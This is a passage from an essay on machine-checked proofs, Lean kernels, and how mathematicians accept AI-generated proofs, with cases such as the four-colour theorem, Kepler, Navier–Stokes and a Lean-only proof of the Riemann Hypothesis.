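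An author's standing also has no effect on whether a formal proof passes. De Moura tells audiences that they need not trust him or his automation: "You only need to trust the small kernel." The kernel checks a Fields medallist's proof the same way it checks an unknown amateur's. Some Fields medallists have wanted that scrutiny. Vladimir Voevodsky took up proof assistants after mistakes came to light in his own published work. In 2020 Peter Scholze challenged Lean's users to formalize one of his theorems. Presumably nobody knew the argument better, but Scholze said that after being obsessed with the proof for much of 2019, he still had "some small lingering doubts." A team led by Johan Commelin verified it with only minor corrections and, according to de Moura, without fully understanding it.

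Human readers also get tired and skim what looks routine, while the kernel makes the same comparisons on page 1,000 as on page 1. This matters more as proofs get longer, because a human community becomes much less likely to read them properly, while a machine needs only more time and memory. Hales's formal proof of the Kepler conjecture ran to about 500,000 lines, and Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 26 times as long.

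The most important advantage, given the volume of AI-generated proofs, is that checking a proof usually takes far less work than finding one. In the odd-square example, someone had to think of 2k² + 2k, but checking the result took only arithmetic. Mathlib contains about 2.5 million lines by more than 700 contributors, and de Moura reports that one of the new kernels checks the whole library in about 100 seconds, using eight processor threads. That figure somewhat understates the work, because it excludes expanding people's tactics into the finished proof terms that the kernel checks. Buzzard's trouble with the 13 million lines shows that the whole job can require powerful hardware. But a large computer is much easier to obtain than a few hundred qualified readers with months to spare.

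Rechecking also helps when a definition changes. When a contributor rebuilds the library, Lean identifies the proofs that no longer work, and the parts that still check "do not need human revalidation," in de Moura's words. This partly answers the 1979 complaint that a verification would not carry over to a program one line different from the original. The old proof may still fail, but the programmer immediately learns where. Human acceptance has no equivalent, since nobody rereads the literature every time a definition changes.

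The case is simpler for programs in one respect. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, observes that, at least in theory, once the statement is correct the contents of the proof are irrelevant and "only its existence matters". Many mathematicians would object to that as a description of their subject, but few programmers would, because hardly anyone hopes to learn something from a proof that a decompressor handles every file correctly. Langley notes that a sufficiently complicated proof can exhaust the checker's memory, and that someone has to repair the proofs when the code changes. He thinks AI may take over much of the repair work.

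All these advantages concern whether a conclusion follows. They don't help if the statement being proved is badly chosen, and a formal proof may still be useless to someone who wants to learn from it. Philosophers were arguing about the second limit well before AI systems wrote proofs.

### Azzouni, Rav and proofs that exist only in formal form

Logicians have an exact definition of a formal proof, or derivation, but mathematicians almost never write one, which raises the question of what makes an ordinary proof rigorous. In *Mathematical Rigor and Proof*, Hamami (2019) quotes the mathematician Saunders Mac Lane's answer that a proof is rigorous if someone has written it, or could write it, as a series of inferences from the axioms of set theory by stated rules. Hamami thinks this standard is too high because proofs in everyday mathematics depart so far from it.

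In 2004, the philosopher Jody Azzouni proposed a looser connection. He argued that an ordinary proof's role is to convince mathematicians that a derivation exists, and that it need not be an abbreviated derivation itself. Smoke can similarly convince someone that there is a fire without resembling one. Weatherall and Wolfson point out that this view can explain why mathematicians agree on which proofs are correct far more readily than people in most fields agree about anything. In his account, the proofs they accept are the ones that successfully indicate a derivation, which a machine could check.

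Yehuda Rav had argued nearly the opposite in 1999. In *Why Do We Prove Theorems?*, he called ordinary proofs "the locus of mathematical knowledge" and argued that their content, including the methods people invent while looking for them, goes far beyond the theorems they establish. He also thought that formalizing an argument cuts its link to the subject matter. A mathematician who writes about groups or surfaces has those objects in mind, whereas a derivation consists of symbols rearranged according to rules.

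On Azzouni's view, a proof that exists only as a Lean file lacks nothing as far as correctness goes, because an ordinary proof is only evidence that a formal derivation exists, and the Lean file is one. Tanswell (2015), in *A problem with the dependence of informal proofs on formal proofs*, argued, mainly against Azzouni, that each informal proof corresponds to too many different derivations for any one of them to explain why it is correct. Larvor (2016) criticised a different view, on which an informal proof is a sketch of a derivation or a recipe for one. The proof would then have to show that a suitable derivation exists, which is itself a mathematical conclusion, so a regress threatens. Both objections concern the step from an informal proof to an unwritten derivation, which is unnecessary when the derivation has already been written. But a Lean file with no readers does not explain anything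 to anyone, and Azzouni's view, which was meant to explain why mathematicians agree, gives no reason to think that a derivation is useful for anything besides establishing its theorem.

On Rav's view, the same file would establish a theorem but contribute very little mathematics, like a ruling from his oracle. This seems right if nobody reads the file. But a Lean file contains more than the oracle's verdict. It includes definitions, intermediate results and an argument connecting them, and people can search it for ideas, as mathematicians now have to do with the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Weatherall and Wolfson, explaining Rav's position in a 2024 draft, denied that automated provers could come up with any new ideas, which is hard to maintain given the Riemann proof.

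Rav also doubted that every mainstream informal proof could be formalized in a first-order system, the kind of logic in which mathematicians usually state set theory. Later work is evidence against this. Hales lists formal proofs of the four-colour theorem, the odd-order theorem and Fermat's Last Theorem, and mentions a project at Meta that formalized a large part of 26 textbooks in 2026. Lean uses type theory instead of first-order logic, but Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that shows how to translate a closely related type theory into set theory with some additional axioms. Tanswell's warning still applies, because successful formalization shows that derivations are available, but not that they are what made the informal proofs convincing.

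### Friedman's objection

Friedman makes a related point about the person who believes the result in his essay for Proofs and Prompts. He borrows from the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes the idea that deduction is a dialogue between a prover, who wants to establish a claim, and a skeptic, who resists until the argument compels agreement. Friedman accepts that Lean mechanizes the skeptic, but he denies that a certificate from a mechanical skeptic can replace doubting the claim oneself.

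His reason is that doubt teaches people something. He uses an example from the mathematician David Bessis, that a straight line meets a circle in at most two points. Someone who tries to picture a line crossing the circle three times will fail, and will see why the claim is true. Someone who reads only that Lean has accepted the theorem doesn't gain that understanding. They believe the theorem because a respected system has approved it, so Friedman calls their belief an appeal to authority.

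The best reply is that relying on Lean's authority is closer to relying on a well-tested measuring instrument than to taking an expert's word. Anyone who doubts a Lean proof can repeat the check, use a kernel by a different programmer, or write a new one, whereas nobody can rerun a famous mathematician's judgment. Doubters can also see how well the kernels perform in the Lean Kernel Arena, which publishes the results of running many checkers on valid and invalid proofs and ranks the checkers first by how many invalid proofs they accept. No journal publishes comparable figures for its referees.

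This reply does not remove the need for trust. Most people who believe a Lean result will never rerun the check, and those who do still depend on software and hardware they did not build. But personal study is fallible too. A reader who reaches page 400 of a proof relies on a memory of having checked page 1, and on not having been tired when they checked it. For long proofs, it is far from obvious that personal study is safer than machine checking.

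Friedman's point is stronger if it is about knowledge rather than reliability. Weatherall and Wolfson describe a similar idea that the philosopher Kenny Easwaran calls transferability, which is that a proof should let readers come to know the result without relying on anyone's testimony. The odd-square proof does this in one line. No one can get that kind of knowledge from thirteen million lines of Lean, however many kernels accept them, so a mathematician who wants it will have to wait until someone writes a proof that people can follow.

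## The case for dividing the work between machines and people

The third position combines the case for formal proof with much of the community side's argument about understanding. In mathematics, machines would check proofs, while people would be responsible for the statements and explanations and would decide what belongs in the permanent body of mathematics. For programs, a machine would check the code against its specification, and people would be responsible for the specification and for keeping the code understandable enough to change.

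### The reply of 2009

Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009) argued in *Social processes, program verification and all that* that formal verification and social processes support each other. They agreed with De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) that people work together to develop proofs and programs, but saw no conflict between this and machine checking. By then they could point to verified software of a kind the 1979 authors had thought unachievable, including a C compiler.

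The 1979 paper objected that formal proofs would be impossibly long. A formal proof of one of Ramanujan's conjectures, for example, would supposedly take about 2,000 pages. Asperti and colleagues replied that nobody has to expand a proof down to the axioms. Once a computer has checked a lemma, later proofs can cite it, and the computer checks only what is new. They also pointed out that programs are long texts in strict formal languages and work most of the time. Programmers must therefore have ways of managing such texts, and mathematicians could borrow them.

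De Millo and colleagues had called a proof a message. Asperti and colleagues, drawing on a 2005 article in *Science*, added that it is also a certificate. Since Euclid, the same text had both established that a theorem was true and explained why. They suggested that computers could do the certifying and people the explaining. Ideally, software would generate the certificate from a proof written for human readers. That was still a distant hope in 2009, when Hales estimated that formalizing one textbook page took a week. AI systems can now generate certificates this way, but they can also produce the certificate first and leave people to work out the explanation afterwards, which the 2009 paper did not discuss.

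Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan did not want a checker to decide what mathematicians publish. A proof may pass without contributing anything of interest, and people may still learn from one that fails, as they did from the counterexamples to Euler's formula.

Deciding what to keep is also a human job. Joseph Myers, who contributes to Mathlib, gave an example in *Discussion* (Buzzard, 2025), a thread on the Lean users' forum. An AI system might write 1,000 clean proofs on top of an awkward definition without reporting a problem, while a person who kept running into the same inconvenience would probably change the definition. Myers compared this to the computer scientist Peter Naur's view that programmers write a program's text and also build a shared understanding of the reasons for its design.

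### Tao's pipeline

Tao's essay of August 2026 describes the human share of the work in more detail. He starts with a simple goal, solving as many open problems as possible, and revises it each time he finds a way to meet it without helping mathematics. At first, even wrong solutions would count, such as the proofs of the Riemann Hypothesis that mathematicians regularly receive by email. Requiring verification excludes these, but correct proofs that nobody understands would still count. His final version has five stages.

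| Stage | What it adds | Why it can fall behind the stage before it |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | A proposed solution | It comes first, and AI makes it much cheaper |
| Verification | Good reason to think the solution is correct | Proposed proofs arrive faster than people or software check them |
| Exposition | An account that other mathematicians can follow | Clarity is harder to measure than correctness, so it is harder to automate |
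| Digestion | Acceptance by mathematicians, who use the result in their own work | It depends on volunteer editors and referees, and authors cannot do it for them |
| Canonicalization | A place in textbooks, in the most natural form and with the best proof | It requires broad agreement among experts, which forms slowly |

The stages advance at different rates because AI speeds up some more than others. First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on unpublished research problems, gave ten problems to four systems this year. Expert referees passed at least one solution to seven of the ten problems, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. Tao reports that a website that collects Paul Erdős's problems had dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of which no expert had volunteered to vouch for. He calls this a move from proof scarcity to proof abundance, and notes that journals, prizes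 and hiring practices are all based on the assumption that proofs are scarce.

Human authors tend to leave traces of what they found difficult, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and readers can use these to see where to slow down. An AI system may smooth these traces away, and the loss is easy to miss. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, call such proofs "odorless" because experienced mathematicians rely on something like a sense of smell to judge an argument before checking it. Part of a good smell is a clear strategy, which makes a local mistake more likely to be repairable. Readers need that reassurance less when a kernel has checked the proof, but a clear strategy also helps them judge whether the method would work on other problems.

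Tao builds on Thurston's 1994 essay, which measured success in mathematics by "whether what we do enables people to understand and think more clearly". Early in his career, Thurston proved theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, so quickly that other mathematicians left the subject, thinking there would soon be little left to prove. He concluded that they had wanted to understand the subject more than to have answers. His experience shows that what Tao calls proof indigestion, when results come faster than people can understand them, can happen without machines.

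### The Navier–Stokes proof

The pipeline had its first major test three weeks after Tao posted his essay. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that such a flow can break down. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model found the solution.

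The agents took 88 hours, and a second model spent another 17 hours formalizing the proof in 616,000 lines of Lean. OpenAI also released a 166-page written proof. Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, found no public sign by 20 September that anyone had read all of it. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, said the problem had "apparently been settled" and promised an unhurried review.

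Machines could do part of that review quickly. By 17 September someone outside the company had reported rebuilding the formal proof, apart from one corollary, and auditing its axioms. People still had to confirm that the Lean theorem matched the official problem, and Gamburd knew of no announcement that anyone had done so. Mathematicians also had to decide how much the theorem mattered, since a kernel can check the proof but not whether it answers the question they cared about. The proof relies on an outside force acting on the fluid. According to Scientific American, the official problem allows this force, but most experts leave it out because they had assumed it made no difference.

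The announcement also started a dispute over credit. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge had spent a year on the problem, using a method that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. In August, Buckmaster and Alpöge had proved a breakdown for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. OpenAI began its own effort on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that Anthropic's models had solved a Millennium problem. Buckmaster believes OpenAI's system followed the same approach as his, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the two appeared to differ. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) treated the central question as whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools to work on unpublished discoveries. Twenty-five Fields medallists declared that the companies' push to solve problems as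 a benchmark was harming mathematics.

Both teams had used Lean. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (Fortnow, 2026) describes it as a kind of time stamp that lets people claim a theorem before they have written it up in a way others can follow. Buckmaster held back one result because its Lean check had not finished. Waiting for the check is a sensible way to avoid announcing mistakes, but a team that has already secured its claim has less reason to do the slow work of explaining its proof.

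### Whether an unexplained proof is complete

Some who would divide the work disagree with Tao's view that a proof no human can explain is incomplete. They say that the machine check settles whether the theorem is true, and that only an explanation is still missing. Park (2026), in *The Wandering Must Continue*, grants that people can have every reason to trust a certificate without understanding the result, and treats understanding as a separate achievement.

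Park illustrates this with the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100. Adding them one at a time gives 5050. Another method is to write the list forwards, then backwards underneath. Each of the 100 columns adds up to 101, so twice the sum is 100 × 101 = 10,100, and the sum is 5050. Both methods establish the answer, but only the second shows why it is correct. It also gives the general formula n(n + 1)/2 for the sum from 1 to n.

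Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, gives the example of Niels Henrik Abel, who proved that no general formula built from arithmetic and roots solves equations of degree five or higher. Évariste Galois later explained why, using the symmetries among an equation's solutions. Mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's proof, while Galois's ideas transformed algebra. Still, it would be odd to say that Abel's theorem was unproved until Galois explained it. The example does not refute Tao's rule, because Tao asks for a clear explanation rather than the most illuminating one, and Abel could presumably explain his own argument.

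Suppose Tao and Park had both considered the Navier–Stokes proof before anyone had read it. They could have agreed that the kernel had accepted it, that the Lean theorem matched the official problem, that other mathematicians could safely use the result, and that somebody should explain it. They could still have disagreed about whether the proof was complete. No further fact about fluids or Lean would settle this disagreement, because it is about whether a proof should explain a theorem as well as establish it. If it should, a large part of the work remained.

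Gamburd thinks more is at stake. He calls a theorem "revealed" if nobody can understand it and people believe it on the authority of whoever or whatever certified it, and he compares such theorems to medieval articles of faith. Mathematicians already rely on theorems they have not checked, but he likens that trust to a promissory note, since a trained reader can always ask to see the proof. He concedes that people can presumably read OpenAI's 166 pages, so he worries mainly about future proofs that no one could follow in a lifetime. The comparison with faith seems overdone, as does Friedman's talk of an appeal to authority, because anyone can run the check again.

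The wording can still affect who gets paid and praised. Tao wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first to a proof and more for exposition and refereeing, and calling unexplained proofs incomplete supports that change. Park worries that universities and funders will stop funding human understanding once machines can generate and check proofs, and so proposes "comprehension residencies", funded positions for people who reconstruct and simplify important machine proofs. Mathematicians could adopt both proposals. But Park's description is clearer for someone who only needs to rely on a theorem, because calling its proof "incomplete" suggests that the theorem might be false.

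### Rules for granting acceptance

The most widely endorsed set of rules is the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop in the Netherlands. More than 4,400 people have signed it, and its institutional supporters include the International Mathematical Union and the Mathlib Initiative. It makes human authors solely responsible for the correctness of what they publish, including anything an AI system contributed, and says they should disclose their tools and provide formal proofs where feasible. It also says that credit belongs to humans. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper would not meet that standard because it names only the company as its author.

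The declaration is more tentative about what mathematical organisations should require. It says their standards "might include" human descriptions of the central arguments and, when appropriate, formal verification. It says more firmly that press releases and blog posts cannot replace peer review. Some of the caution may come from how hard it was to get everyone to agree. Rodrigo Ochigame, one of the drafters, told Scientific American (*Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*, 2026) that in his experience no other text of that length had involved so much debate.

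Bachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, objects that the declaration's recommendations protect the culture of mathematics more than its values. This is a good objection to the demand for peer review, at least as far as correctness goes. Independent verification is among the declaration's values, and a public Lean file allows more of it than a referee's private report. But referees also judge significance and proper credit, which are also among its values. The objection doesn't apply to the suggested human descriptions, since these directly aid understanding.

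In *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, Gowers explains why he did not sign the declaration, although he had attended the workshop. According to Gamburd, Gowers would give credit to people who explain machine results and connect them to the rest of mathematics. The economist Robin Hanson suggested something similar after the Navier–Stokes announcement but withdrew it within hours. Hanson noted that mathematicians have good ways of agreeing on whether a proof works, but few for agreeing on who has explained one well. Any plan to reward understanding will have to solve that problem.

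In 2025, the mathematician Emily Riehl proposed a stricter rule, which prompted the forum thread Myers took part in. Riehl would not count AI-generated text as a proof until a proof assistant had checked it. She deliberately set a higher standard than the one for human proofs, whose authors can often supply a missing argument. Timothy Chow replied in the thread that an argument's origin should not matter once someone has properly vetted it. He added that the rule would tempt people to hide their use of AI, because admitting it could mean months of work in Lean. AI systems can now do most of that work, so the temptation is probably smaller.

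Tao thinks nobody should publish a result unless the people submitting it can show that they could give a clear, correct, expert-level talk on it, with proper credit to others. DeMillo and Lipton later issued a similar challenge, but Tao leaves correctness to the verification stage and uses the talk to test understanding. A talk can show understanding that isn't apparent from a manuscript. Buckmaster and Alpöge called the first draft of their proof the worst write-up they had ever seen, but Buckmaster explained the proof's main ideas to Tao in a half-hour phone call.

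The best objection to this test is that some theorems may have no proof that anyone could explain. Asperti and colleagues pointed out that a short statement can require an enormously long proof, and that logicians can show there is no general limit on how long the proof must be relative to the statement. They saw no reason to expect interesting theorems to be an exception. Tao's rule could then keep a true and important theorem out of the journals permanently. A long proof can still pass if its strategy can be explained, as a speaker can do for the four-colour theorem without going through its nearly 2,000 cases. The hard case is a proof with no strategy that a person could grasp. Mathematicians might treat such a theorem as they now treat the Riemann Hypothesis while they look for a proof they can explain.

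Mathematicians could also withhold acceptance as a sanction, as Gamburd proposed after the Navier–Stokes announcement. AI companies compete for mathematicians' recognition of their results. He therefore urges mathematicians to cooperate with companies that respect the field's norms and to refuse acceptance, openly and by name, to those that do not. A company would break these norms if it trained on unpublished work that users entered into its tools, raced its own users to publication, or refused to say where a result came from.

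Gamburd agrees that the certificate settles whether the theorem is true and thinks the community decides only whether it is "yet mathematics", so Lamport's complaint about deciding theorems by "a general election" does not quite apply. But mathematicians would find the sanction hard to enforce. The American Mathematical Society welcomed OpenAI's result as a milestone on the day it was announced, and anyone can build on a public Lean file without permission. Chow's point about origins raises a more basic difficulty. A company's bad conduct is a good reason to deny it prizes, credit or cooperation, but it has no bearing on the theorem. If mathematicians withheld acceptance for that reason, an engineer who heard that they had not accepted a result could no longer tell whether they doubted the theorem or disapproved of the company.

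## Whether mathematicians accept proofs that nobody has read

Since 1976, mathematicians have had to deal with proofs that nobody could read in full. AI systems began writing such proofs much later. Mathematicians' responses are good evidence of what persuades them, but do not show that they were right to be persuaded. A mathematician can believe and use a theorem without having read its proof, but this is less than full acceptance.

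### The four-colour theorem

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours suffice for any map, which Kempe had tried and failed to prove. They argued by contradiction. If some maps need five colours, one of them must be the smallest, and certain arrangements of countries cannot occur in it. The simplest is a country with exactly three neighbours. Merging that country with one of its neighbours gives a smaller map, so four colours are enough for it. When the country is restored, its three neighbours use at most three colours, which leaves one for the country itself, so the original map did not need five colours.

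Appel and Haken listed nearly 2,000 arrangements and argued that any smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one of them. A computer then checked that none of the arrangements could occur in such a map, so no such map exists. The computer's check was too long for anyone to do by hand.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that anyone who accepted this theorem had to change their idea of what a proof is. Mathematicians had always expected a proof to be surveyable, meaning that a person can look it over and verify it. Nobody had surveyed the computer's part. People believed it because a machine had run and indicated success, which is a fact about a physical device, like an instrument reading. Tymoczko concluded that mathematics now rested partly on experiment. He imagined a Martian genius called Simon, whose results mathematicians come to trust so much that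 they write "Simon says" in place of a proof. He thought "by computer" was the same kind of appeal, although we have better grounds for trusting computers.

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that people need surveyability to check a proof, but that it is not part of what makes something a proof. That seems right, but it leaves much of Tymoczko's argument unanswered, because he was also asking how anyone knows the theorem is true.

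The part of the proof meant for human readers caused trouble too. Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to verify Appel and Haken's proof but soon gave up, finding it easier to construct their own. Their proof, published in 1997, followed the same general plan with 633 arrangements and still needed a computer. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in Coq that covered both the mathematical argument and the calculations. Fukui points out that this answered the worry about trusting the program by replacing special-purpose code with a general logical kernel. The proof still had an experimental element, since a kernel also runs on a physical machine, but a kernel that checks proofs in every field gets far more testing than a program written for one theorem.

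Few mathematicians seem to have doubted the four color theorem by 2005, so Gonthier's proof probably confirmed what most of them already believed. The 1997 proof may have done more to persuade them, because a second team had reached the same result with a new list of configurations and new programs.

### The Kepler conjecture

The Kepler conjecture is that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more of space than the pyramid grocers stack oranges in, which fills about 74 percent. In 1998 Hales announced a proof with some 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computation. After years of work, referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* reported that they were 99 percent certain it was correct but could not check all the computations. Robert MacPherson, an editor of the journal, told Hales that the referees had "run out of energy". The journal published the main paper in 2005.

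By then Hales had started the Flyspeck project, which set out in 2003 to formalize the whole proof and finished in August 2014. The referees had no particular step in mind that looked wrong, but they were unsure because they had not checked everything. A second panel would have faced the same three gigabytes with the same limited patience. It might have raised the estimate from 99 percent to 99.5, but it could not have reported that every step was correct. Flyspeck ended the doubts because the proof assistants' kernels checked every step, in both the text and the calculations. People then had to trust only the proof assistants and a short formal statement about spheres, which a mathematician can read in an afternoon.

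The published account of Flyspeck has 22 authors, who had to understand the Kepler proof in great detail to put it into formal language. The proof therefore received both a complete machine check and its closest human study yet. The two together can succeed where refereeing fails, but we can't tell from this case which of them mathematicians found convincing.

### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

In December 2020, Scholze asked Lean's users to check a theorem from condensed mathematics, a new foundation he had developed with Dustin Clausen for subjects that combine algebra with ideas of closeness and continuity. They needed the theorem to bring the real numbers into the theory. Study groups around the world were working through condensed mathematics, but Scholze wrote that, as far as he knew, all of them had stopped short of this proof. He thought nobody else had dared to look at its details.

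This casts some doubt on the view that using and teaching a theory exposes its mistakes. Mathematicians were enthusiastically reading and teaching this one, but they had paid little attention to its hardest step. Readers may also have assumed that a Fields medallist's theorem was correct, and Scholze was one of the few people who could know how little scrutiny it had received.

The formalization reached its first milestone in early June 2021, when Lean had checked the part of the proof that worried Scholze, and he announced that this had settled his doubts. In late July, Quanta Magazine's *Proof Assistant Makes Jump to Big-League Math* (2021) described the result as a proof assistant's first real contribution to the leading edge of research. The team finished the full theorem on 14 July 2022. Scholze said he also learned what made his proof work, because he had to explain it to answer the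 team's questions. As with Kepler, people studied the proof extensively while formalizing it. But Scholze's doubts were about correctness, and they ended once Lean had checked the argument, more than a year before the project was complete.

### Perelman, Mochizuki and the finite simple groups

The Poincaré conjecture describes when a three-dimensional space is essentially a sphere. Perelman posted his proof online in 2002 and 2003, in three papers that totaled under 70 pages and left out many details. Three teams then wrote out the argument. Huai-Dong Cao and Xi-Ping Zhu's version took up 328 journal pages, Bruce Kleiner and John Lott's took 269, and John Morgan and Gang Tian wrote a book. Perelman was awarded a Fields Medal in 2006 and a Millennium Prize in 2010, and declined both. Mathematicians accepted the proof because several groups had rebuilt it, although no journal had refereed his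 papers and no machine had checked them.

Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture had nearly the opposite history. He posted it in 2012, and in March 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix went to Kyoto to discuss it with him. They reported a gap at a step called Corollary 3.12 and thought no small change could repair it. Mochizuki rejected their reading. He was chief editor of the journal that published the proof in 2021, but a committee that excluded him decided to accept it. Refereeing could not settle the disagreement, which was already public and specific. Mathematicians who could not see how Corollary 3.12 followed did not learn why from hearing that anonymous referees were satisfied. A formal proof could have shown them the missing steps, but nobody has produced one.

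Granville's *Accepted proofs* (2023) discusses flawed proofs that mathematicians could correct because the plan behind them was robust. This helps explain why Perelman's and Mochizuki's proofs were received differently. Perelman's readers found many details missing, but they could supply them by following his plan. Scholze and Stix thought Mochizuki's plan itself broke down at Corollary 3.12.

Mathematicians have also accepted a human proof that no one person has read. The classification of the finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups, spans hundreds of articles by about a hundred people. Its leaders declared it complete in 1983, but one case stayed open until Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed it in 2004 with a proof of more than 1,200 pages. Other mathematicians used the result throughout. Their trust turned out to be justified, at least after 2004. According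 to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the startup Axiom Math formalized the classification in November 2026, and the errors it found in the published papers were minor and correctable.

So before machines were involved, mathematicians relied on proofs that nobody had read in full, provided that somebody had read each part. Harald Helfgott's proof of the ternary Goldbach conjecture, that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes, took longer to confirm. He announced it in 2013, but the first version had problems, and the corrected argument grew to more than 500 pages. A formal proof settled its correctness on 10 November 2026.

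### What Alpöge released

Ten days later, a proof appeared that nobody had read even in parts. The zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, which mathematicians extend to complex numbers *s* where the sum itself has no finite value. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that these other zeros all have real part ½. Their positions affect how accurately a standard formula estimates the number of primes below a number *x*, because a zero with real part σ contributes an error that grows roughly like *x* to the power σ. If the conjecture holds, the total error is never much larger than √*x*, which is about as small as it could be.

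On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and of the corresponding statement for Dirichlet *L*-functions, which describe primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13. He published a four-page note that did not contain the proof, and an archive of 175,187 Lean files with 17,374,215 lines. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that volunteers counted around 819,000 theorems and lemmas in the archive and no comments. Alpöge also had a 250,000-page prose version, but considered it too unreadable to post. Reading it at 50 pages a day would take nearly 14 years. He admitted that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

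The argument is based on a method that Sergei Stepanov used for a simpler, related problem about equations over finite number systems. Suppose an equation has *N* solutions in such a system, and we construct a polynomial of degree *D* that is zero at all of them. A polynomial has at most *D* zeros, so *N* is at most *D*. If each solution is a repeated zero, counted *m* times, then *mN* is at most *D*, and *N* is at most *D*/*m*. A large *m* can give a much better bound. Ordinary whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero, so Alpöge and Claude imitated repetition with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive suggestion about the chain's length, which was roughly √*X* for a sum over primes up to *X*.

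An online atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), sets out how the pieces fit together:

1. The theta lifts and other tools from number theory give an upper bound on a weighted sum over primes. The bound is only slightly larger than √*x*, and it holds throughout arbitrarily late stretches of numbers, each running from some *Y* to *Y* to the power 3/2.
2. A zero with real part greater than ½ would conflict with this bound, so there are no such zeros.
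3. The zeros that Riemann's conjecture concerns come in pairs, *s* and 1 − *s*. A zero with real part less than ½ would have a partner with real part greater than ½, which step 2 rules out. All of them must therefore have real part exactly ½.

Mathematicians already understood steps like the second and third well. Nearly all the difficulty lies in the first.

### How people checked it

Checking began within hours of the release, and Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who edits a number theory journal, kept a public log. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all the files had compiled without errors by 16:43 UTC that day, and that Lean's kernel had accepted every file by about 18:17. An independent kernel called nanoda took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads to accept the exported proof, which was more than 60 gigabytes. A newer checker, con-leche,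 which comes with a formal proof of its own soundness, took just over three minutes on 64 threads. It also confirmed that the theorems matched the intended statements, including the definition of the Riemann Hypothesis that experts had earlier vetted for Mathlib.

None of the checkers rejected anything, though an older version of con-leche could not check the proof because it did not support one of the types of object in it. Another checker reached its step limit on five files, which had to be rerun with a higher limit.

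Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran a separate set of checks from the published archive. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records that all of them had passed by 21 November. That day the Lean and Mathlib communities announced that they had "full confidence" in the proof and that it satisfied all four of Buzzard's tests. By then, dozens of people had compiled it and obtained the same export file.

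The announcement came slightly before the checking was complete. On the morning of 22 November, two versions of Lean's kernel were still checking the full export, and Maier reports that Buzzard was waiting for the comparator tool to finish. Announcing early was a small risk, since Lean's kernel had already accepted every file separately and other kernels had accepted the whole export. By the end of the month, Fukui could cite acceptance by six kernels.

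A sceptic might be more concerned that Anthropic's model helped both to write the proof and to test it, since Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. This would have been a serious weakness if theirs had been the only checks. However, the kernels, not Claude, determined whether the proof passed. Sutherland also published the exported proof, its digital fingerprints and the commands for checking it, so anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the test without an AI system.

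Several groups repeated a procedure with different instruments, logged the results and dealt with equipment that did not work. In this respect, Tymoczko was right that mathematicians can come to know a theorem much as scientists come to know an experimental result. But the comparison with "Simon says" fits less well, because no one could examine how Simon reached his judgments or check them against those of rival Simons.

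### A human proof on the same day

Another proof of the generalized hypothesis appeared on 20 November. Alessandro Masullo had written it without AI, and Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, had studied it for months and given extensive feedback. Their colleague Ravi Vakil posted the draft in a hurry because of Alpöge's release. The plan had been to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish the writing, and to announce the proof only after enough people had looked at it. In *Hurried Announcement*, Vakil (2026) wrote that the proof was "so far looking good" and that he had great faith in Conrad's judgment.

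The draft was 940 pages long. According to Torres, readers using AI models had reported problems in it within hours. The news agency IANS (2026) reported that Vakil thought the problems would have to be resolved before mathematicians could accept the proof.

The two proofs concerned the same famous problem and appeared on the same day. Conrad, an excellent reader, had spent months on Masullo's proof, while nobody had read Alpöge's. By the next evening, Alpöge's proof had a certificate and Masullo's was in doubt. Masullo's draft came out before it was ready, so this comparison is not a fair measure of what human review could have achieved with another year. But mathematicians did not treat months of expert reading as a substitute for a check, nor did they doubt Alpöge's theorem just because nobody had read its proof.

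### How much people can explain

On the day of the release, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three new results by how well people had digested them. The first was a readable proof about the Euler equations. The second, a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations without an outside force, had a clear strategy but still needed a properly written paper. Alpöge's proof came last because it existed only in Lean. Tao expected digestion to take some time, but thought having a human author to talk to would help.

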